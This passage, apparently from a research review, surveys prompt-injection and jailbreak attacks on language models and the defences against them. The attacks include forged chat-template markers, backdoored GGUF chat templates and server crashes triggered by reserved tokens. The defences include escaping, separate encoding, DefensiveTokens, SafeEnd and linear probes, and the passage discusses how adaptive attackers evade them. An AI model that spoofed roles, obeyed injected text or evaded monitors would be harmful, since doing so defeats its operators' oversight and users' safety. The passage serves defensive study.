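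That setting was designed for web pages, where a visitor could submit text containing code that other people's browsers would run. Handlebars prevents this by escaping the text. It replaces characters that have a function in HTML with codes that a browser displays but doesn't act on. The escaped characters include angle brackets, quotation marks and ampersands, but not square brackets, colons or hash signs. A second setting inserts text unchanged.

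The default therefore alters a forged marker only if the marker happens to contain one of those characters. Rashidi checked six families of markers by passing them through the software:

| Marker family | Main characters | Types of marker | Types left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatML (used by Qwen) | Angle brackets | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | Angle brackets | 3 | 0 |
| XML-style tags | Angle brackets | 4 | 0 |
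| Llama 2 | Angle and square brackets | 6 | 2 |
| Speaker names | Colons | 2 | 2 |
| Markdown headings | Hash signs | 2 | 2 |

This result doesn't depend on any model. Escaping also alters the marker so that it no longer matches its vocabulary entry, and the tokenizer therefore can't turn it into a reserved token.

How much escaping helps depends on the model. Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four models, with the attacker's text in either an escaped or an unescaped slot. In one type of attack, the attacker told the model to drop its task and print a particular word. Escaping lowered the success rate from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini. It made little difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97% to 91%) or GPT-4.1 mini (96% to 94%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed, with or without escaping. In the other type, the attacker asked for a secret that the developer had told the model to keep, and escaping had no statistically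 significant effect on any model.

The results for GPT-4o mini mostly match the table. Escaping reduced the first attack's success rate from 56% to 12% when the attack used Llama 3's markers, but the rate stayed at 100% when it used speaker names and colons. XML-style tags are a partial exception, because escaping alters all of them but only reduced the success rate from 94% to 75%. The model may still recognise an altered tag, or it may follow the instruction without needing a tag.

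These tests put the developer's instructions and the attacker's text in the same user message. Rashidi describes this as a common way to use Handlebars, but this arrangement gives the developer's instructions no higher role than the attacker's. The zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 applies only to these fairly simple injections. In one test, Edelman and colleagues got newer Claude models to follow simulated conversations most of the time.

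Escaping can't replace a structural separation between instructions and data. A developer who switches to a different family of markers could lose the protection that escaping gave, without any warning from Handlebars. Sending outside text as a separate message with its own role at least avoids presenting it as part of the developer's instructions.

### Altered chat templates

A model's chat template is a program that runs every time someone uses the model. Most are written in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops. Templates need these features for jobs such as formatting tool calls, but the features also let a template add hidden instructions to only some conversations. For example, a template could add an instruction to call grass purple whenever the user mentions a picnic, but format every other conversation normally.

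In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in GGUF files, which package a model and its template together. People often run open models from compressed versions in this format, many of them made by volunteers. Anyone who repackages a model can alter the template without changing the weights.

The team tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, using 500 factual questions in each condition. Average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% when a question met the template's hidden condition, and changed by less than two points otherwise. With the condition met, Llama-3.1-70B answered almost nothing correctly, while Qwen3-4B still got 68% right. In other experiments, altered templates planted links in replies or redirected an agent's tools. None of these experiments tested whether a template can get a model past its safety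 training, but they show that it can control a model in other ways.

This attack differs from both a jailbreak and an ordinary prompt injection because the user and every web page the model reads may be harmless. It also means that a safety test of the original model provides little evidence about the safety of a repackaged copy, even one with identical weights.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the models. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for checking the models they download.

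Developers fixed an earlier flaw in llama-cpp-python, another program for running models, that let a malicious template run any code on the user's computer. The fix, released in 2024, does not restrict what a template can write into the prompt.

A user can compare a downloaded template with the original developer's version, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. But companies often customise templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean tampering. Checking templates centrally may be more practical. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review one by one.

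The researchers made the altered templates in this study themselves, so the study doesn't show how common malicious templates are. There is evidence that attackers use the same distribution channel. Fogel and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company ReversingLabs on malware in Hugging Face models, but malware in a model file is a different problem from hidden instructions in a template.

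### Reserved tokens and server crashes

Reserved tokens can also cause failures unrelated to refusal. Ding and Xu found that some inference servers crashed when a user's message contained certain reserved tokens. The servers' code did not check whether these tokens described the request accurately, so when they were wrong, it tried to use data that didn't exist.

On vLLM, one text message stopped the engine. On Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, the first message left the server in a faulty state and the next one crashed it. Many users can share one server, so a single message could interrupt service for all of them. In some of the other programs tested, only the sender lost service.

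Ding and Xu reported the fault to ten companies and software projects in July and August 2025. Their talk listed these responses:

| Response | Companies and projects |
|---|---|
| Fixed | vLLM, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft |
| No response | SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face's server, Ollama |
| Did not accept it as a vulnerability affecting others | MLX, Meta |

Some of the projects that had not responded may have since fixed the fault. Developers also judged the same type of problem differently. Meta treated it as users disrupting only their own service, while Google and Microsoft corrected it.

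A fault that corrupts a server's memory can be more serious than a crash, so Ding and Xu used an automated program to search for ways to read or change other users' conversations. They found none, but they tested from outside, without access to the servers' internals, and said the question needed deeper research. The demonstrated fault is therefore one of reliability, and someone could trigger it accidentally by pasting technical documentation into a chat.

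### Benchmarks for code interpreters

Operators normally confine a code interpreter to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, network connections and computing resources a program can use. Researchers have tested whether models refuse to run harmful code even when a sandbox is available to contain it.

In Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), models complied with an average of 35% of requests to attack the interpreter they were connected to. These included attempts to take control of its environment and to exhaust the host computer's resources. The paper recommends training models to refuse such requests, but only as an extra layer of security after a well-protected sandbox. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) adds that refusals are also useful because they can alert security staff to an attack in progress.

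*RedCode* (2024) is a larger benchmark, with 4,050 prompts that ask an agent to run risky code. The agent works in an isolated Docker container, and scripts check what the code did. Another 160 prompts ask for malware. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, RedCode found that agents were more likely to reject dangerous operations on the computer than code with subtle bugs. This is understandable, since a bug may be hard to notice and a request to run buggy code need not be malicious.

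*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) focuses on requests that use up processing time, memory or disk space. Its benchmark, CIRCLE, has 1,260 prompts, made up of 60 direct requests and another 60 that each appear in 20 versions with different innocent-sounding explanations. Chua sent them to seven models with their companies' own interpreters, and GPT-4.1 sorted the results, including its own.

| Outcome (%) | Refused | Ran successfully | Timed out | Other |
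|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6 | 16.4 | 28.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0 | 20.3 | 53.0 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8 | 19.8 | 65.1 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0 | 40.5 | 20.9 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6 | 38.2 | 14.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 38.9 |
| o4-mini | 7.1 | 70.2 | 12.2 | 10.5 |

The "Other" category combines code that didn't do the task, questions to the user and offers of a safer alternative. GPT-4.1 refused only about 6 of the 1,260 prompts, and o4-mini refused about 89.

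The table doesn't show that any company's service was at risk, although Chua sees these results as a sign of serious vulnerability. The prompts stayed within the usual limits of interpreters, such as 1 to 2 gigabytes of memory, and a legitimate user might ask for a demanding calculation. A program that finishes within those limits has done no obvious harm, and a timeout may mean a limit worked. Google documented a 30-second limit for its sandbox, while Chua found no published limit for OpenAI's, so the higher timeout rates for Gemini partly reflect Google's settings.

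The model o4-mini refused 7.4% of the prompts with an innocent-sounding explanation, or about 89 of 1,200, but at most one of the 60 direct requests. The claim that such explanations weaken the models' defences therefore isn't true of o4-mini's refusals.

Comparing CIRCLE with CyberSecEval 2 also does not show that models have become less safe. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, including CIRCLE, RedCode and the CyberSecEval series. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and define both harm and refusal differently, so their refusal rates measure different things. None reports a standard measure of agreement among judges on which replies were refusals.

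Refusal also addresses only some of the ways an agent can cause damage. *SABER* (2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on software projects and classified 6,015 runs that ended in harm. In 47.7% of these runs, the model had misunderstood the task. In another 25.4% it followed an injected instruction, and in 25.1% it complied with a harmful operation. Better refusal training would most directly address that last group, whereas a sandbox can limit the damage whatever the cause.

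### What sandboxes add

Judging an agent by what it says it will do can greatly overstate the harm it does. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents with malicious skill files, which contain instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. With files written by GPT-5-mini, judges counted the agent Qwen Code as exploited in 362 of 471 runs (76.9%), mainly based on whether it said it intended to carry out the planted command. A separate search for evidence that the command had run confirmed it in only one of the study's 5,629 runs. The paper cautions that missing evidence doesn't prove that nothing ran, but the 76.9% rate can't be used to estimate actual damage.

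The review that describes RedCode also reports that capable models can find and exploit flaws that researchers deliberately leave in a sandbox container. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) is designed to measure how much such protections help in practice. It runs six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, with their security mechanisms on and off, and records attack success and the useful work completed.

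A strict sandbox can block useful work. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that sometimes needs to upload a report. With a restrictive sandbox, they observed no harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary tasks in one experiment and 12 of 24 in another. Letting a separate program send approved uploads restored the lost function but also let some secrets out. These experiments used only one model, so the exact rates may not apply to others. The conflict doesn't depend on the model, however, because any connection that lets an agent send a legitimate report could also carry information it shouldn't send.

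## Trials of defences

A developer can defend against these attacks before text reaches the model, during training, in the prompt, or by monitoring the model as it runs. Each trial mainly measures how far the defence lowers the attack success rate. But a defence can lower that rate by making the model refuse whole topics, including harmless requests, so the better trials also measure how well the model does ordinary work or how often it refuses such requests.

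### Encoding outside text separately

The usual tokenizer option for encoding typed markers as ordinary text misses many tool markers, so Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that covers them. The operator labels the parts of the prompt that come from outside, such as web pages and emails, and the encoder processes them separately, using a copy of the tokenizer that does not search for added tokens. Every typed marker in those parts becomes ordinary tokens, which decode to exactly the original text. The method needs no training.

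Developers can easily get this wrong without noticing. If they join all the parts into one string before encoding it, the characters of a forged marker merge back into a reserved token. The shortcut of calling the tokenizer's core directly drops leading spaces and emoji, but it appears to work on the plain marker strings that a developer would probably test.

On InjecAgent, encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four model families, but by much less on Qwen3-8B. It had little effect on how often the model finished the user's task. In the AgentDojo banking tests on Llama-3.1, that rate fell from 26.6% with reserved markers to 24.0% with markers split into ordinary text.

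The encoder also interferes very little with ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues ran it on 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, and it changed no tokens. They also had an agent attempt 57 ordinary tasks three times, and it completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without. The difference is almost certainly variation between runs, because clean text produces the same tokens either way. The encoder alters only text that contains a marker, such as documentation about chat templates.

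An attacker who adapted to the encoding regained most of the lost success, so the encoding's benefit on direct harm fell to only about 2 to 12 points. The encoding is still worth using because it stops less persistent attackers and has almost no drawbacks.

An interface can also restrict what users send. In the ChatBug experiments, a few agreeable words at the start of the assistant's real turn greatly increased compliance. A service can prevent users from supplying those words by accepting only complete messages and always opening the assistant's turn itself, but developers then can't use prefilling for legitimate purposes. A service can also reject any message that contains the text of a reserved token, although it would then reject harmless questions about templates too. Neither rule restricts someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

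### Retraining against ChatBug

Jiang and colleagues tested three defences on Vicuna, the model their attacks had affected most. Self-Reminder adds a system message that tells the model to be responsible. SafeDecoding changes the model's token probabilities as it writes to make unsafe replies less likely. The third defence, adversarial training, fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks. Jiang and colleagues used 60% of their examples for training and the rest for testing.

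The table shows attack success rates as judged by Llama Guard 2. The last column is the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following that is marked out of 10.

| Defence | Plain request (%) | Markers removed (%) | OpenAI's early template (%) | Fixed opening (%) | Tailored opening (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 6.28 |
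| Self-Reminder | 5.8 | 16.3 | 2.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.0 | 55.0 | 3.3 | 90.0 | 83.7 | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 0.0 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 6.02 |

Self-Reminder and SafeDecoding worked well against the foreign template but did little against a tailored opening. Adversarial training was more effective overall. After five passes through the training data, attacks that removed the markers almost never worked, but those using OpenAI's template still succeeded on a third of the requests. After 20 passes, no attack succeeded more than 6.4% of the time.

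Jiang and colleagues emphasise that this training lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02. They compare this to a fall from about the level of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to below that of the 7-billion-parameter one. However, the drop is about 4%, and they report only one score for each version of the model. SafeDecoding lowered the score more (by 0.35 points) and gave much less protection. Adversarial training therefore had the best trade-off of the defences in this trial, though MT-Bench doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

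The protection may also be narrower than the last row suggests. The test examples used the same attacks as the training examples, and AdvBench contains many near-duplicate requests. The trial shows that Vicuna learned to resist these attacks, but it is weak evidence that it would resist other openings or formats.

Developers could train models on requests written as code in the same way, by pairing refusals with unfinished programs that contain harmful requests. A convincing trial would need to test the model on kinds of program that were not in its training data, because models that resist one code-based attack are often vulnerable to another. It should also include ordinary programming tasks, since a model that refuses to complete unfinished code would be a poor programming assistant.

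### Training models to distinguish speakers

AI companies train their models to follow a ranking of roles, often called the instruction hierarchy, but this helps only when a model correctly identifies who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues point out that role spoofing exploits the hierarchy instead of bypassing it. For example, a model that always obeyed its user over a web page would still obey a web page that it mistook for its user.

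A more direct approach is to train the model to identify the speaker. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to do this, but protection against one kind of cue barely extended to the other.

| Correct answers (%) | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
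| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Other forged markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

None of the tested injections were in either copy's training data. The copy trained on forged markers was trained on only four styles, but it answered correctly on seven new ones, including imitations of Qwen's own template. Developers therefore need to anticipate each kind of deception, but not every spelling of a marker.

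Edelman and colleagues did not try the obvious next step of training one model on both kinds. They expect that more sophisticated attacks might still succeed, because adding difficult cases to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model learns a reliable rule. The copies only answered questions about who had written a passage, so the experiment didn't test whether they would resist an injection when working as agents.

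Some researchers have instead changed the model's design, for example by attaching a role label to every token or keeping each speaker's text in a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues note that the published trials of these designs report better resistance to prompt injection but don't test forged markers.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", combines a fixed prompt format with fine-tuning. The application puts the trusted instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt, and a filter deletes any imitation of the separators from the data. The developer also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data sometimes contains an injected instruction and the correct reply ignores it. A later method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer the reply to the real instruction over the reply to the injected one.

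### Five vectors before the prompt

Retraining changes a model for everyone who uses it, including developers whose applications never handle untrusted text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that each developer can turn on or off. The model's provider creates five new tokens, and developers who want the protection put them before the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, so without these tokens it behaves exactly as before.

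The new tokens have no spelling. Each is only an input vector, and the provider adjusts the numbers in it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\log p(y \mid [t; x])$$

where $t$ is the five vectors, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the reply that the undefended model gave to the original, clean prompt. Half of the training prompts contain an injected instruction. The loss is low when the model gives its usual reply whether or not someone has tampered with the data. This is StruQ's training objective, applied to about 20,000 numbers instead of billions of weights. It took an hour on four graphics processors.

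Chen and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also retrained these models with StruQ and SecAlign, and tried two defences that use ordinary wording. Reminder adds an instruction not to follow any instructions in the data, and Sandwich repeats the user's task after the data.

The table gives averages over the four models. The first two columns cover attacks that try to make the model print a particular word, using either fixed wording or text that a program has optimised against the defended model. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks on which a judge model preferred the tested model's reply over GPT-4 Turbo's.

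| Defence | Fixed attack (%) | Optimised attack (%) | InjecAgent (%) | Preferred replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 95.2 | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Reminder | 58.5 | 97.9 | 33.3 | 27.4 |
| Sandwich | 68.4 | 99.8 | 12.8 | 29.9 |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.7 | 48.8 | 5.2 | 29.7 |
| StruQ, all weights | 0.0 | 28.8 | 0.6 | 28.1 |
| SecAlign, few weights | 0.6 | 37.4 | 2.0 | 28.7 |

The five DefensiveTokens vectors did almost as well as retraining against fixed attacks, with hardly any loss of quality. They halved the optimised attack's success rate, but StruQ reduced it further. These are averages, and the results varied widely between models. With DefensiveTokens, the optimised attack succeeded 24.6% of the time on Llama-3.1 and 73.6% on Qwen2.5. StruQ reduced quality mostly in Falcon3, whose share of preferred replies dropped from 30.7% to 25.3%.

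The wording defences did much worse. Reminder raised the attacks' success rate on InjecAgent from 26.6% to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the wide range of values a vector can take. By one measure of size, the trained vectors are more than 100 times as large as those of ordinary tokens, so typed instructions probably can't have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues also trained the five vectors for the end of Llama-3.1's prompt instead of the beginning. The attack stopped working, but the share of preferred replies fell from 28.5% to 5.1%.

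This defence is only for prompt injection. It trains the model to keep following the user, so it doesn't help when the user is the attacker. Chen and colleagues say it doesn't apply to jailbreaks.

### A refusal after the request

SafeEnd, by contrast, is a defence against jailbreaks. It comes from a different team, the Chen and colleagues who measured many-shot attacks on newer models. SafeEnd adds one fixed demonstration of the assistant refusing a harmful request, placed after the user's final request. In the colour example, the operator would follow "What colour is grass?" with a short exchange in which the assistant declines to name the colour of a lime.

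The demonstration is the same for every model and request, and the operator needs no access to the model's weights. The table compares SafeEnd with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, using many-shot prompts with HarmBench requests. Chen and colleagues measured the extra time on prompts with 64 demonstrations.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Extra time per request | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
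| None | 63.5 | none | none |
| Ten safety examples in the prompt | 55.0 | 0.3 seconds | none |
| Goal Prioritization | 52.0 | 7.5 seconds | none |
| MTSA | 28.0 | none | 5.5 hours |
| MUSE | 25.0 | none | 4.2 hours |
| SafeEnd | 4.2 | 0.05 seconds | none |

MTSA and MUSE fine-tune the model on multi-turn conversations. Goal Prioritization is slow because it generates five replies and ranks them.

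SafeEnd also did little harm to ordinary use. Llama-3.1's average score on seven ability tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6 with SafeEnd and to 32.1 with MUSE. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the model wrongly refused 9.0% without a defence, 9.2% with SafeEnd and 28.0% with MUSE. Qwen2.5's false refusals on a similar test doubled with SafeEnd, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect by treating each harmful demonstration as a small, temporary training step. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, they recorded the internal state at the end of a harmful request and saw it move steadily toward the states for harmless requests as they increased the demonstrations from one to 16. They write the total shift with SafeEnd as

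$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

where $x$ is the request, the first term is the push from the harmful demonstrations and the second is the opposing push from the safe one. They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has given the model a strong, concentrated response to refusals.

This can't be literally true of models such as Llama and Qwen. In these models a token's state depends only on the tokens before it, so a demonstration placed after the request can't change how the model represents the request. It can only affect the state from which the reply begins. A simpler explanation is that the most recent example has the most influence. The test of position is consistent with this. The attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the safe demonstration at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle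 and 4.2% with it at the end. Position may also explain why ten safety examples elsewhere in the prompt had so little effect.

Some of the results need independent confirmation. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, to 0.0% on all four models and both sets of requests, even where they had succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the weaker many-shot attacks succeeded 3.5% to 4.9% of the time on every model, whether their success rate without the defence was 10% or 96%. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the stronger attacks should fail completely when the weaker ones don't. Refusal of all requests can't be the explanation, because scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

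Zheng and colleagues found that several defences from 2024 or earlier were weak against their few-shot attack, which combines template markers with selected demonstrations. The main SafeEnd experiments don't include that attack, so they don't show whether one safe demonstration would stop it.

### Asking the model, and reading its states

Edelman and colleagues realised that role spoofing is easier to detect than most failures, because the software that runs a model can always identify which text came from a tool. If the model treats part of a tool's result as the user's words, the mismatch is a warning sign of spoofing.

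The first defence tested was to ask the model who had sent each passage. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this identified every injection in a test of 1,000 conversations and raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean ones. But an attacker who expected the question could make the check miss most or all of the injections. Asking about every passage also takes a lot of computation.

Their second method uses linear probes that estimate whether each token came from a tool. They trained the probes on artificial conversations filled with random tokens, which worked better than training on realistic text, perhaps because random tokens have no style for a probe to learn. For each tool result, the detector scores every token on how unlikely it is to have come from a tool, then uses the highest score. Averaging the scores would let an attacker hide a short injection in a long, harmless document.

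Edelman and colleagues tested the probes on 2,156 clean samples from AgentDojo, their own agent tasks and a public set of agent conversations. For the attacks, they kept only injections that had succeeded against the model at least once in eight runs, which left 3,909 for Gemma and 6,743 for Qwen. The probes detected more than 99% of these injections with no false alarms. They did better than classifiers trained on examples of injections and the best of more than 100 probes based on the design of Ye and colleagues.

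With zero false alarms in 2,156 samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14% (the 95% upper limit, roughly 3 divided by 2,156, if the samples are independent). Even that limit is optimistic, because the curve that shows the result uses the test data to set the alarm's threshold. Suppose an agent service reads a million tool results, and 100 of them contain a working injection. A probe that catches 99% of the injections and has a false-alarm rate of 0.14% would raise 99 correct alarms and about 1,400 false ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the service does after an alarm. Asking the user to confirm an action is a minor nuisance, but stopping the task would be more disruptive.

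The probe takes little compute because it reads states the model has already computed. However, only whoever runs the model can use it, and it detects only role spoofing. It would miss an injection that persuades the model without imitating anyone. It would also miss a code-form request or a set of planted demonstrations in the user's own message, because no tool is involved.

Companies have begun to use similar methods. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, which describes linear probes that flag injected instructions.

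### Input and output classifiers

A classifier that checks requests or replies can look for any harmful content, unlike a role probe, so it is relevant to jailbreaks as well as injections. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues expected such classifiers to work against ChatBug, but said companies used them less than other defences because they caused delays and false alarms. Anthropic has since put filters around its Claude models, and these stopped most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues had collected.

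The computing time a classifier needs depends on what it does. In the SafeEnd comparison, Chen and colleagues included a simple input filter that blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability. It took 0.9 seconds per request because it runs the text through the model an extra time. It lowered the success rate of many-shot prompts on Llama-3.1 only from 63.5% to 56.5%. Planted dialogues are fluent, so such a filter has little to detect. A classifier trained to recognise harmful content is more likely to catch them, but it also needs computing time for every message.

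If a classifier correctly detects an injection in a web page and stops the agent, the attacker doesn't take control, but the user's task remains unfinished. The DefensiveTokens paper left detectors out of its comparison for this reason. Its goal was a model that ignores the injection and still gives the user a good answer.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most attackers will eventually learn how a widely used defence works, and Zhan and colleagues note that recent defences often fail once attackers adapt to them. The trials differ considerably on this point.

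| Defence | Attacks in the trial | Did the attacker know of the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding | Fixed markers, then a search for substitutes | Yes |
| Retraining Vicuna | New examples of the same attacks | Not in the main experiments |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B | Unseen injections of both kinds | No |
| DefensiveTokens, StruQ and SecAlign | Fixed wording, then optimised text | Yes |
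| SafeEnd | Four existing attacks | Not in the main experiments |
| Asking the model who spoke | Injections that ignored the question, then ones that expected it | Yes |
| Role probe | Unseen injections, including those that expected the question | Not of the probe itself |

The measured protection shrank wherever the attacker knew of the defence. Against DefensiveTokens, for example, the attack succeeded on average 1.7% of the time with fixed wording and 48.8% with optimised text. SafeEnd's lower figure of 4.2% does not show that it is the better defence, because the two defences address different attacks and only the 48.8% comes from an attacker who had studied the defence. A fairer test of SafeEnd would let an automated attacker see the safe demonstration and revise its prompts in response.

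The role probe caught every injection written to defeat the direct question. This was only a partial test, because those injections were meant to influence what the model said, not its internal states. A harder test would search for injections that both work on the model and evade the probe.

The attacker in the DefensiveTokens trial had the model's weights and could use them to calculate how each change to the text would affect the model. Someone attacking a hosted service usually can't do this, so the 48.8% figure may overstate the risk there. The figure is realistic for an open model, because the attacker can download the weights and prepare the text in advance.

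A person who runs an open model at home can simply leave out separate encoding, SafeEnd, probes and classifiers, because these all depend on the operator. Retraining is the only defence in the table that remains in the downloaded weights, and a determined user can weaken it by fine-tuning the model again.
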